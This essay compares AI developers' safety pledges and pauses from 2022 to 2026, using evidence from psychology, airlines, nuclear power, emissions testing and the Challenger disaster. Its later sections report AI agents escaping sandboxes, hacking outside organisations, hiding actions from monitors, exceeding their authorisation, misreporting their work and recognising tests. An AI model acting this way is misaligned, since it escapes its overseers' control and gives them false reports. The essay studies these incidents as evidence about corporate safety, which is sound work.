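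Announcing an intention can make people less likely to act on it. This happens when the intention is part of how they want others to see them and others notice it, apparently because they already feel like the person they wanted to be. If companies behave similarly, praise for a safety pledge could make them put less effort into keeping it. But a company may lose staff and customers if it breaks a public promise, which gives it a reason to follow through that many individuals lack.

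### The hurried seminarians

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, tested whether people act on good intentions under time pressure. They asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and record a short talk. Some were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured man whom two religious officials have passed by. The others were to discuss careers for seminary graduates. The researchers told some students they were already late, told others to go right over, and told the rest they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

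Among the students with time to spare, 63% helped in some way, compared with 45% of those in a moderate hurry and 10% of those who were late. Measures of how and why the students were religious did not predict who helped. The researchers concluded that being in a hurry affected whether students helped, while the topic of the talk made no significant difference. They also noted that some students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man.

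This conclusion is famous, but the evidence for it is limited. The analysis covers only 40 students, and an error in the random assignment put too many in the middle group. The paper does not list the group sizes, but the percentages and averages fit groups of 8, 22 and 10. The 10% is therefore one student out of ten, and the 63% is five out of eight. A gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

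The claim about the parable is weaker still. A 2008 blog post, *The Good Samaritan Experiment*, rightly argues that the data do not support it. Of the students who were going to talk about the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. With so few students, this difference of 24 percentage points is not statistically significant, but that is no reason to think the true effect is zero. The data are compatible with anything from a slight drop in helping to an increase of about 50 points. The correlation with helping was 0.25 for the topic and 0.37 for hurry (ignoring the sign), so the study cannot show that the situation mattered much more than what the students had on their minds.

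The study also offers slight evidence that good intentions matter most when people have room to act on them. Darley and Batson rated help on a scale from 0 to 5. Among students with time to spare, those preparing to discuss the parable averaged 3.8 and the others 1.7. Among those who were late, the averages were 1.0 and 0.5. The gap was smaller among late students, as one would expect if hurry stops people from acting on their values, but the difference between the gaps is far from statistically significant and the unhurried group had only eight students.

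The lack of any link with religious outlook is also weaker evidence than it seems, because everyone in the study had chosen to train at a seminary and the study had no comparison group of students indifferent to religion. The same problem affects comparisons of AI developers whose founders all say they want to benefit humanity.

Some of the hurried students in Darley and Batson's experiment seemed not to have recognised that the man in the doorway might need help until they thought about it afterwards. Others arrived visibly anxious after choosing between helping him and reaching the researcher who was waiting for them. Darley and Batson wrote that "conflict, rather than callousness" could explain why they did not stop. An engineer who skips a test to meet a launch date may likewise be trying not to let down colleagues.

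### From players and students to companies

Of the race game's findings, the tendency to copy a rival is the most likely to apply to companies, because people also copy each other's moves in many other repeated games. Players copied safe moves as well as unsafe ones, and were less likely to choose Unsafe when they had just seen their rival choose Safe. This gives modest support to Anthropic's claim that a careful developer makes others more careful. But the players saw every move as soon as the round ended, whereas a company can hide a shortcut and may struggle to prove that it hasn't taken one. A developer could therefore respond to recklessness that it only imagines.

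The effect of larger stakes is less clear. Players could earn a bonus of at most £5, and some may have chosen Unsafe because it was more fun. People with billions of dollars at risk would presumably think harder, but they would also have much more to lose by falling behind, and investors and lenders would press them to keep up.

The gap between intention and behaviour is probably wider in a company than in the experiments on exercise and diet, because a chief executive also depends on managers, engineers and investors, while someone who decides to exercise only has to persuade themselves.

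However, a company can prepare for pressure in ways that the participants could not. The players had two minutes for each decision and nobody to consult, and the students had only the time it took to walk through an alley. A board can require outside testers to finish before any model is released, and it can set this rule months before a launch, when it does not yet know whether the company will be ahead or behind. It can also give the final decision to people whose pay does not depend on the launch date. The testing rule does not rely on anyone noticing a danger while rushing, but it offers no protection if the same executives can rewrite it once a rival catches up.

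## Evidence from other hazardous industries

Frontier AI has too few companies and too few recorded accidents to show whether careful habits make a developer safer. Manufacturing, aviation and power generation have more of both. Researchers in those industries have tested whether workers' views of their managers' priorities predict injuries, and whether competition or low profits make firms more dangerous.

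### Safety climate and injuries

*Safety climate* is workers' shared view of how far management puts safety first. Researchers measure it with questionnaires and average the answers across a team or site, provided its members largely agree. Zohar and Luria (2005) distinguish the policies a company enacts from those it formally declares, and treat the enacted ones as showing its true priorities. Workers can judge these priorities well because they see what happens when following a safety rule would delay production. In Morrow's (2009) study of rail workers, safe behaviour was more closely linked to tension between work and safety than to either of the other two aspects of climate measured.

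*Workplace Safety* (Christian et al., 2009) pooled 90 studies of accidents and safe behaviour at work. Teams and organisations with a better safety climate tended to have fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of −0.39. The correlation between an individual worker's view of the climate and that worker's own accidents was only −0.14. Squaring these figures shows that climate accounts statistically for about 15% of the variation in injuries between groups and 2% between individuals. Both measures of climate had a correlation of about 0.5 with safe behaviour. A weaker link with accidents is expected, because whether an unsafe act hurts anyone depends partly on luck.

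The true correlation is probably weaker than −0.39. Christian and colleagues used only published studies, and researchers may be less likely to publish when they find no effect. Most of the studies also collected both kinds of data at about the same time, and being injured at work is likely to lower someone's opinion of management.

Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, therefore separated studies that counted injuries before the climate survey from those that counted them after it. The table gives their results for groups of workers. A negative figure means a better climate goes with fewer injuries.

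| What came first, and what came later | Correlation | Studies | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries, then climate | −0.29 | 10 | 251 |
| Climate, then injuries | −0.24 | 11 | 448 |
| Belief that management is committed to safety, then injuries | −0.30 | 10 | 431 |
| View of safety procedures, then injuries | +0.19 | 4 | 96 |

Safety climate predicts later injuries, but injuries predict later climate at least as well. Beus and colleagues call the difference "very small", and the margins of error overlap widely. The correlation of −0.24 between climate and later injuries is useful but not strong. If both followed a bell curve, about 58% of groups with a below-average climate would go on to have more injuries than average, compared with 42% of the others. The true relationship also seems to vary a lot between workplaces, which may be why Cooper and Phillips (2004) wrote, in *Exploratory analysis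 of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, that researchers had struggled for 25 years to demonstrate a link.

Workers' belief that management was committed to safety predicted later injuries more consistently than overall safety climate did. Their opinion of the safety procedures did not predict fewer injuries, but only four studies tested this, too few to rule out a modest benefit. This is a reason to be cautious about grading AI developers on their written safety frameworks.

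Safety climate also predicted injuries less well in studies that counted them over a longer period. The average period was only nine months. If the same is true of AI developers, we can learn little about a company in 2026 from a reputation for caution it earned in 2023.

Two weaknesses in the data distort the measured link between safety climate and injuries, in opposite directions. Some questionnaires ask how dangerous the job is, which exaggerates the link, because roofers get hurt more often than clerks whatever their managers think. But an American government audit suggested that as many as two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear punishment. If that fear is more common where the climate is bad, the worst firms' injury records look too good and the true link is stronger than the measured one.

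Staff signatures on the pacing letter are a poor substitute for a safety climate survey, in which employees would report what their own managers do when a test could delay a launch.

### Airlines with thin profits

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, a period in which they had nearly a thousand accidents. She assumed that each flight has a small chance of an accident, which depends on the airline's finances and operating conditions:

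expected accidents = departures × exp(*a* + *b* × profit margin + other factors)

The profit margin is the previous year's operating profit as a share of revenue. Using the previous year avoids mistaking a drop in profit caused by an accident for a cause of that accident. The other factors include the length of flights, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and the year. The year is included because flying became much safer over the period.

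Her main estimate of *b* is −0.969, so a margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher goes with about 7% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, this would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Good management could explain both higher profits and fewer accidents, so Rose also compared each airline only with itself in other years. The effect became larger and clearer. The same rise in margin goes with 19% fewer accidents at the smallest airlines and 13% fewer at the medium-sized ones. For the largest, the estimate is 5% fewer, and the true effect could easily be zero. Rose suggests that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American safety regulator, may watch the largest airlines more closely, or that they may find it easier to raise money when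 profits fall.

She also looked at incidents, meaning hazards that did not end in an accident. At small airlines, a one-percentage-point rise in profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer incidents. At the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. More reports do not necessarily mean more danger, because a safety-conscious airline may report more of its incidents. AI companies' incident counts are hard to compare for the same reason.

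This evidence does not show that competition caused crashes. When the US government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, some people feared that the airlines' good safety record had depended on those controls, but Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards. If competition reduced some airlines' profits, it may still have made them slightly less safe than they would otherwise have been, but any such effect was too small to interrupt the long-term improvement in safety.

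Later evidence complicates the link with profits. Peter Madsen studied 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU, the Utah university where he works, airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident became 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline's performance differed from its target, in either direction. Accidents were most likely at airlines close to their targets, where a small saving could make the difference between meeting and missing them.

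Rose's results imply that an airline in serious financial trouble is more dangerous than a financially healthy one, while Madsen's imply that it may be safer. The two studies cover different periods and measure finances differently, and troubled airlines may have attracted closer inspection by the 1990s. Madsen's pattern resembles Stafford and colleagues' prediction that a trailing competitor cuts corners when it still has a real chance of winning. Madsen doubts that managers consciously cut safety spending to hit a financial target.

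### Reactors under new owners

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned all of America's nuclear power reactors. Regulators set prices that let a utility earn a return on its investment, largely regardless of how well the plant ran. Many states then opened their electricity markets, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that had to compete on price.

Some policymakers feared that companies buying nuclear reactors would ignore safety. Hausman (2011), a working paper, also records the opposite argument, that a company that makes its money by selling electricity will work hard to avoid expensive shutdowns. The published version, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014), supports this second argument. After the sales, the reactors improved on various safety measures and generated more power.

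Her method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in safety events at reactors that were sold with the change at those that were not. In an invented example, suppose events fell from 10 to 6 a year at the sold reactors and from 10 to 8 at the others. The general trend accounts for a fall of 2, so she would attribute the other 2 to the sales. This works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales, which nobody can check directly.

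The result is good evidence that the profit motive can improve everyday safety at a reactor, but much weaker evidence about meltdowns. No American reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979, so any such study has to rely on less serious events. Hausman also warns, in a summary for LSE (2014), that ageing plants may run into longer-term financial trouble. An owner with little future income to protect has less reason to look after a plant.

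### Garages that pass dirty cars

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied private garages that test whether cars meet legal limits on exhaust emissions. Customers want their cars to pass, but it is illegal to pass a car that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* uses 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed their customers' cars more often, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

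With 28 million independent tests split into two equal groups and a pass rate of about 90%, a gap of about 0.02 percentage points would be statistically significant, so significance alone does not show that the effect is large. The study is more persuasive about the mechanism. A strict garage loses business to a lenient one, so a garage is freer to be honest when it has no rival nearby.

### Why competition has different effects

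The three industries differ in who suffers when safety fails, what the buyer can see, and how much a regulator requires.

| Industry | Result | Who bears the harm | What buyers can see | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Higher profits, slightly fewer accidents; no rise in risk after deregulation | Passengers and crew, but also the airline | Very little before a crash | Federal inspectors |
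| Nuclear power | Safety improved after sale to competing owners | The owner in a shutdown, the neighbours in a disaster | Nothing, but a stopped plant has nothing to sell | A federal regulator and an industry monitor |
| Vehicle inspection | More competitors, more lenient tests | Everyone who breathes the exhaust | Leniency, which they want | A legal standard that garages themselves apply |

Competition improved reactors because the owner pays for the most common failures, but it corrupted vehicle tests because neither the garage nor its customer pays for the pollution. Even in nuclear power, the owner pays for only part of a catastrophe. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) analyses the Price-Anderson Act, which at the time required about $660 million in accident cover and capped the industry's liability at roughly that amount. Beyond that limit, an operator has no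 financial reason to prevent further harm.

Airlines are an intermediate case. A crash is ruinous for the airline as well as its passengers, but passengers comparing tickets cannot tell which flight is safer, so an airline that quietly saves on maintenance keeps its customers until something goes wrong. Savage argues that mainstream airlines hardly differ in safety because of market failures, without which they would offer different levels of safety at different prices.

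*Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises a broader study, which finds that American firms under competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Firms that had misbehaved later lost ground in their markets, but the effect was significant only where they faced competition. Customers can punish a firm this way only if they learn of the misconduct and dislike it, whereas the garages' customers knew about the leniency and came back because of it.

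The number of competitors is therefore a poor guide to misconduct by itself. In the model of Thanassoulis (2022), markets with many small firms do not lead to misconduct if firms respond to newcomers by specialising, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional reaction. That reaction is probably weaker for a mechanic who passes a smoky car than for one who signs off an aircraft with a cracked wing.

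Frontier AI is closer to nuclear power, where competition helped, for faults that customers want fixed, such as prompt injection, but closer to vehicle inspection for catastrophic misuse. Outside testers whom developers choose and pay are also somewhat like the inspection garages, since a strict tester could lose the next contract to a lenient one.

### How engineers accepted a failing seal

Correlations cannot show how people who care about safety end up approving something dangerous. The best-known account of how this happens is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that managers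 had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find that they broke them to keep to the schedule.

On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one of the boosters' main O-rings by about 0.05 inches. The design allowed for no erosion. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, found in tests that a ring could lose almost twice as much and still seal. There was also a second ring as a backup, so they judged the risk acceptable and the flights continued.

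That decision changed what counted as normal. When erosion returned in 1984, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design, which permitted none. In January 1985, after the coldest launch until then, they found that gas had blown past a main ring. That April, gas burned through the main ring in a different joint and damaged the backup. Each time, they found a cause, made a correction or a calculation, and concluded that the next flight would be safe enough. NASA formally restricted launches because of the problem, then waived the restriction for every later flight.

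Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*. Each step was small, came with an analysis, and relied on the success of the last one, so nobody had to decide to gamble with the crew's lives. But those successes were weak evidence of safety, because even after 24 flights without a disaster, the chance of losing a shuttle could have been as high as about 12% per flight (at 95% confidence).

On the evening before the launch, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, since gas had also leaked past a ring on a warm day. The engineers could have made a stronger case from the earlier flights. All four of the coldest had damage to the rings in this type of joint, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights for which there were data. A split that extreme would arise by chance about once in 250 times. Vaughan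 attributes the failure to a culture in which NASA expected numerical proof before changing an accepted judgement. The engineers shared that expectation, but they had mostly a well-founded worry.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident put more weight on customer pressure. After the challenge from NASA, Thiokol's managers met privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch over the engineers' objections. The commission concluded that they did so to accommodate a major customer. On this reading, Vaughan is too lenient on the managers, because the engineers knew enough to say no and the managers had a commercial reason not to listen.

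Vaughan's account is more convincing for the years from 1981 to 1985, when engineers who had no contract to win also signed off on the damaged seals. The commission's account is more convincing for the evening before the launch, because the managers changed the recommendation without any new data. Even that evening, a delay would have cost Thiokol far less than the accident did, which counts against deliberate recklessness. But people under pressure can sincerely believe what suits them, so the commission's explanation could be right even if the managers were sincere.

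The engineers' good intentions did not protect the Challenger crew. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in writing six months earlier that the booster seals could cause a catastrophe. A survey of attitudes at Thiokol would have found plenty of concern, but it might have missed how much the accepted level of seal damage had risen.

### What carries over to AI

Most of the statistical evidence concerns accidents that are common enough to count, and a company can be good at preventing these without being good at preventing disasters. Beus et al. (2019) note that other researchers have blamed a poor safety climate for the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. But investigators look hard for faults after a disaster, and they might have found the same faults at refineries that never exploded. The official panel on Texas City found that BP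 had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was under control, although preventing slips and falls does little to prevent explosions. An AI developer could likewise reduce the number of rude or mistaken answers without reducing the chance of a catastrophe.

The 2010 meta-analysis offers weak evidence of the same problem. The correlation between safety climate and later injuries was −0.08 in studies that counted only the more serious injuries, compared with −0.24 in studies that included minor ones. But only two studies, covering 50 groups, counted serious injuries alone, so the difference could be due to chance.

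Similar research on AI would be difficult for years because there are too few incidents to study. A researcher comparing accident rates in two equally active groups of airlines would need about 6,000 accidents to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7% difference. Even if one group's rate were half the other's, the researcher would need about 75. Frontier developers have disclosed far fewer than 75 serious incidents, so any effect of attitude or competition would have to be very large to be detectable in the record.

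Regulation also makes it harder to apply these findings to AI developers. The FAA can ground an airline, and the federal nuclear regulator can shut a reactor. Wolak and Taylor partly credit nuclear power's relative success in managing risk to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a nonprofit that the industry pays to monitor its plants closely and give their owners strong incentives to reduce risk. The new plant owners in Hausman's study competed under the supervision of both the regulator and the institute, so her results cannot show what profit-seeking companies would have done without it. AI developers are closer to that unsupervised position because they still set most of their own limits.

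Finally, airlines know how to reduce crashes. Newer aircraft, more frequent maintenance and better training all help, which is why a shortage of money can raise the accident rate. Engineers could also have redesigned the shuttle's joint before the disaster, as they did afterward. AI developers have no proven way to stop agents from exceeding their instructions, so extra money or a better safety climate may improve safety less at an AI developer than at an airline.

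## Commitments and restraint when rivals were close

There have been too few AI accidents for statistics, so a rough substitute is to look at what each developer did when safety meant giving something up. Thirteen such occasions between 2022 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare. In five, a developer relaxed its standards or fell short of a promise, and in eight it withheld a model or paused work on one.

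### Google catches up

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it to the public when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. That December, executives told staff that Google had more to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than a start-up did. Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, management declared a "code red", and in January 2023 the New York Times reported that Google meant to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in releasing AI. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

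Bloomberg later reported that some employees who tested Bard had asked Google not to launch it, and that the head of AI governance had overruled colleagues who thought it wasn't ready. Google called Bard an experiment and warned users that it could be wrong.

Google is one of the few cases in which a company's competitive position changed quickly while its leaders stayed the same, and its caution changed too. Competitive pressure is the obvious explanation, but Google had also learned from ChatGPT's release that the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes. Its earlier caution was largely about its reputation, and that risk turned out to be smaller than it had thought.

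In July 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish safety reports for significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, and the model immediately topped a popular ranking. A short safety report followed about three weeks later, by which time anyone could use the model for free. Google justified the delay by saying that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. If it had, publishing the results on time would have been a small burden, so competition is a weak excuse for the delay.

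### OpenAI's computing pledge and its clause about rivals

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI was clearly ahead at the time, since no rival had matched GPT-4.

The promise covered only the computers OpenAI already had, so it was smaller than it sounded. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20% of today's total is 10% of next year's and 2.5% of the total in three years. Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the full amount and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining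 members to other groups.

The team was competing for computers with OpenAI's own products, so the pressure came from inside the company rather than from a rival. Even a company in the lead can always find a profitable use for spare computers. A lead gives a company spare resources to act on its good intentions only if someone keeps the rest of the company from taking them.

In April 2025, when Google had caught up, OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework and added a clause under which it may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

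These conditions make the clause less alarming than an unconditional right to copy the least careful company, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are met. Through the clause, OpenAI also tells rivals in advance that one company's carelessness may lower the standard for others, which is nearly the opposite of a race to the top.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0 of the policy, dated 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

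The old pledge was always less firm than many readers believed. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy contained an escape clause. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version let it do so if any competitor was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was tying itself to the mast. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic did not correct this impression.

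Anthropic kept the pledge while doing so was manageable. In May 2025 it switched on the stricter protections known as ASL-3, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, although it wasn't sure that its models had crossed the threshold. About a week earlier, it had narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered some employees with access to the model's weights. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says that it could introduce the ASL-3 protections on its own "at reasonable costs". The next levels might have been impossible to reach without help from governments, and the company rewrote the policy before reaching them, so the pledge to pause was never tested when keeping it would have required a large sacrifice.

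Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous. Slower laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Governments had also done less than the company had hoped, and it could not meet some of the higher security standards alone. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in comments to Business Insider.

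A company that must stop when it declares its model dangerous also has a strong reason not to declare it. Under the new policy, Anthropic can say that a risk is too high and carry on. This should make its risk assessments more honest, but it should also make its conduct less safe.

Williams and Freund were critical at first but became mildly favourable, because they think open conditions are better than promises a company won't keep. They value the new risk reports, which are due every three to six months and also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They also note that the company kept its existing protections and promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. But Anthropic still largely grades itself, and a published report that risk is too high will cause less alarm than a halt would. Zvi writes in *Anthropic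 Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some of them now give no weight to any developer's safety commitments.

The most revealing change is that Anthropic now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead. Under the old policy, it began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not have similar ones. Company policy now incorporates the hypothesis that intentions count only when a developer has room to act.

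### Two models that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic seems to have had such a lead by the time it rewrote the policy. Tech Trenches quotes an October 2026 post in which Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay, Anthropic's longest known one of 2026, began in the same month that the company stopped promising to pause for safety, and no pledge required it.

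Anthropic gave an early version of its model, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations in April, and released a safeguarded version, Fable 5, to the public in June. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and web browser and had written working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Immediate public access would have helped attackers a great deal, and the delay gave software makers time to fix some of the flaws.

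The restraint is easier to verify than most, because outsiders knew from April that a stronger model existed and that they could not use it. How much of its lead the company lost is harder to establish, because Amodei made the estimate himself, months later and shortly before his company filed to go public. A limited release also needs less computing power than a general one, and having a model considered too dangerous to sell is good publicity for its developer.

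The other case is the first Claude, which Anthropic held back from 2022 until March 2023 because it believed the model was ahead of anything the public could use and feared that releasing it would speed up the race. In hindsight Anthropic gave up a lot, since OpenAI won the public's attention with ChatGPT instead. But Anthropic could not have known how popular chatbots would become, so it may not have meant to give up so much. The race had already started by the time it released Claude, so waiting longer would not have protected anyone from it.

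### Pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026

Developers held back much more often after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the decision after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that the company moved resources to safety. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

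Anthropic, whose models had breached outside organisations, wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and stopped external cyber evaluations. In September Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. Meta had disclosed on 5 August that Muse had hacked another company during a badly configured test, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It is unclear whether Meta decided on the delay before or after that incident.

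OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it set teams of agents to attack its defences. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming training on 1 October with internet access blocked. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

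OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. Its announcements made the pause seem three times as long as it was. On 22 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported on a pilot review at OpenAI. One flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

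In late September OpenAI also cancelled its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Customers also want such defects fixed, so the decision is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe.

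OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In OpenAI's tests, it scored much like the original GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also notes that it was better at evading some monitoring and showed more signs of recognising tests. He thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly over how it described its work, and seven weeks later released a model that did worse in that respect than the one customers already had, though GPT-6.1 may have been worse than both released models.

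### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's stated reason for postponing its next pretraining run differs from OpenAI's stated reasons for its pauses. Amodei, who announced the delay on 30 November, wrote that it was not prompted by an incident or a credible worry about one. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

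Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model, although some headlines described this as a pause in releasing it. Anthropic separately held some newer models back from general release until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei said such setbacks had caused "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had nevertheless released updated Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

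If leading American developers are three months apart, six weeks is nearly half the gap, while OpenAI's 11 days were about an eighth of it. Anthropic loses less than six weeks, because its researchers are continuing with smaller experiments. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that these would recover part of the lost time.

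Bad publicity could have influenced when and how Amodei publicised the delay, and perhaps its length, but not the original decision to delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day trading began. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October filing, before either event.

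### Who held back, and when

The table classifies each choice as a retreat (the developer relaxed a standard or fell short of a promise) or as restraint (it gave up time or sales).

| Date | Developer and choice | Type | Position at the time | Incident shortly before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Google hurries out Bard | Retreat | Behind | No |
| 2023–24 | OpenAI reportedly withholds promised computing power | Retreat | Ahead | No |
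| March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety report | Retreat | Ahead on release | No |
| April 2025 | OpenAI lets itself lower safeguards if a rival has weaker ones | Retreat | Level | No |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Retreat | Level in public | No |
| 2022–23 | Anthropic keeps Claude private | Restraint | Ahead | No |
| February–June 2026 | Anthropic withholds Mythos | Restraint | Ahead | No |
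| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | Restraint | Level | Yes |
| August 2026 | Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Restraint | Level | Yes |
| By September 2026 | Meta delays Muse | Restraint | Behind | Probably |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training for 11 days | Restraint | Level | Yes |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Restraint | Level | Yes |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays pretraining | Restraint | Slightly ahead | No, according to Anthropic |

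These cases are far from a random sample, since they became public only because a company announced them, an employee talked or a journalist asked. A developer that quietly decides not to train a dangerous model, or quietly skips a test, leaves no record. Companies also have good reason to publicise their restraint and hide their retreats, so we can't infer from the eight cases of restraint and five retreats how often developers hold back. Nor are the cases independent, since six of the eight examples of restraint date from the second half of 2026, when every developer was reacting to the same events.

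Subject to those warnings, the table does not show that leaders exercise restraint more often. Developers that were ahead showed restraint in three of five cases, those roughly level in four of six, and those behind in one of two. The ratings of position are also debatable. For instance, counting Anthropic's private lead in February 2026 would move its dropped pledge into the first group and make the leaders' record three of six.

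The length of the restraint fits the race models better, at least if a lead gives a developer more time for safety. Anthropic's two longest delays, nearly a year in 2022 and about four months in 2026, came when it believed it was ahead of everything on the market. OpenAI paused training twice when it was roughly level with Anthropic, once for about two weeks and once for 11 days. However, a company gives up something different when it withholds a finished model than when it stops a training run, and OpenAI stopped to make specific repairs, which may have taken less time.

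The most capable models are usually the most dangerous, so leading companies could hold back releases longer for that reason, even if they are no freer to delay than their rivals. There is no record of xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek withholding a release for fear of catastrophe. This could reflect indifference, desperation or less dangerous models.

Stated attitudes predict restraint and retreat somewhat better than competitive position does, at least for three of the companies. Anthropic had four cases of restraint and one retreat, OpenAI had three and two, and Google had none and two. The companies rank in the same order by the share of staff who signed the pacing letter. Meta is an exception, because Zuckerberg is the least worried of the American leaders, yet his company has one delay and no retreat in the table. However, Meta also promised less, so it had fewer commitments to retreat from.

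Four of the eight examples of restraint came within about two months after an incident, and Meta's probably did too. The other three were all Anthropic's, and Anthropic accounts for four of the eight examples. If the company made no difference, all three would be Anthropic's by chance about one time in 14. This is the best evidence in these cases that a cautious attitude matters, because a developer that acts before an accident is relying on its own judgement of the risk.

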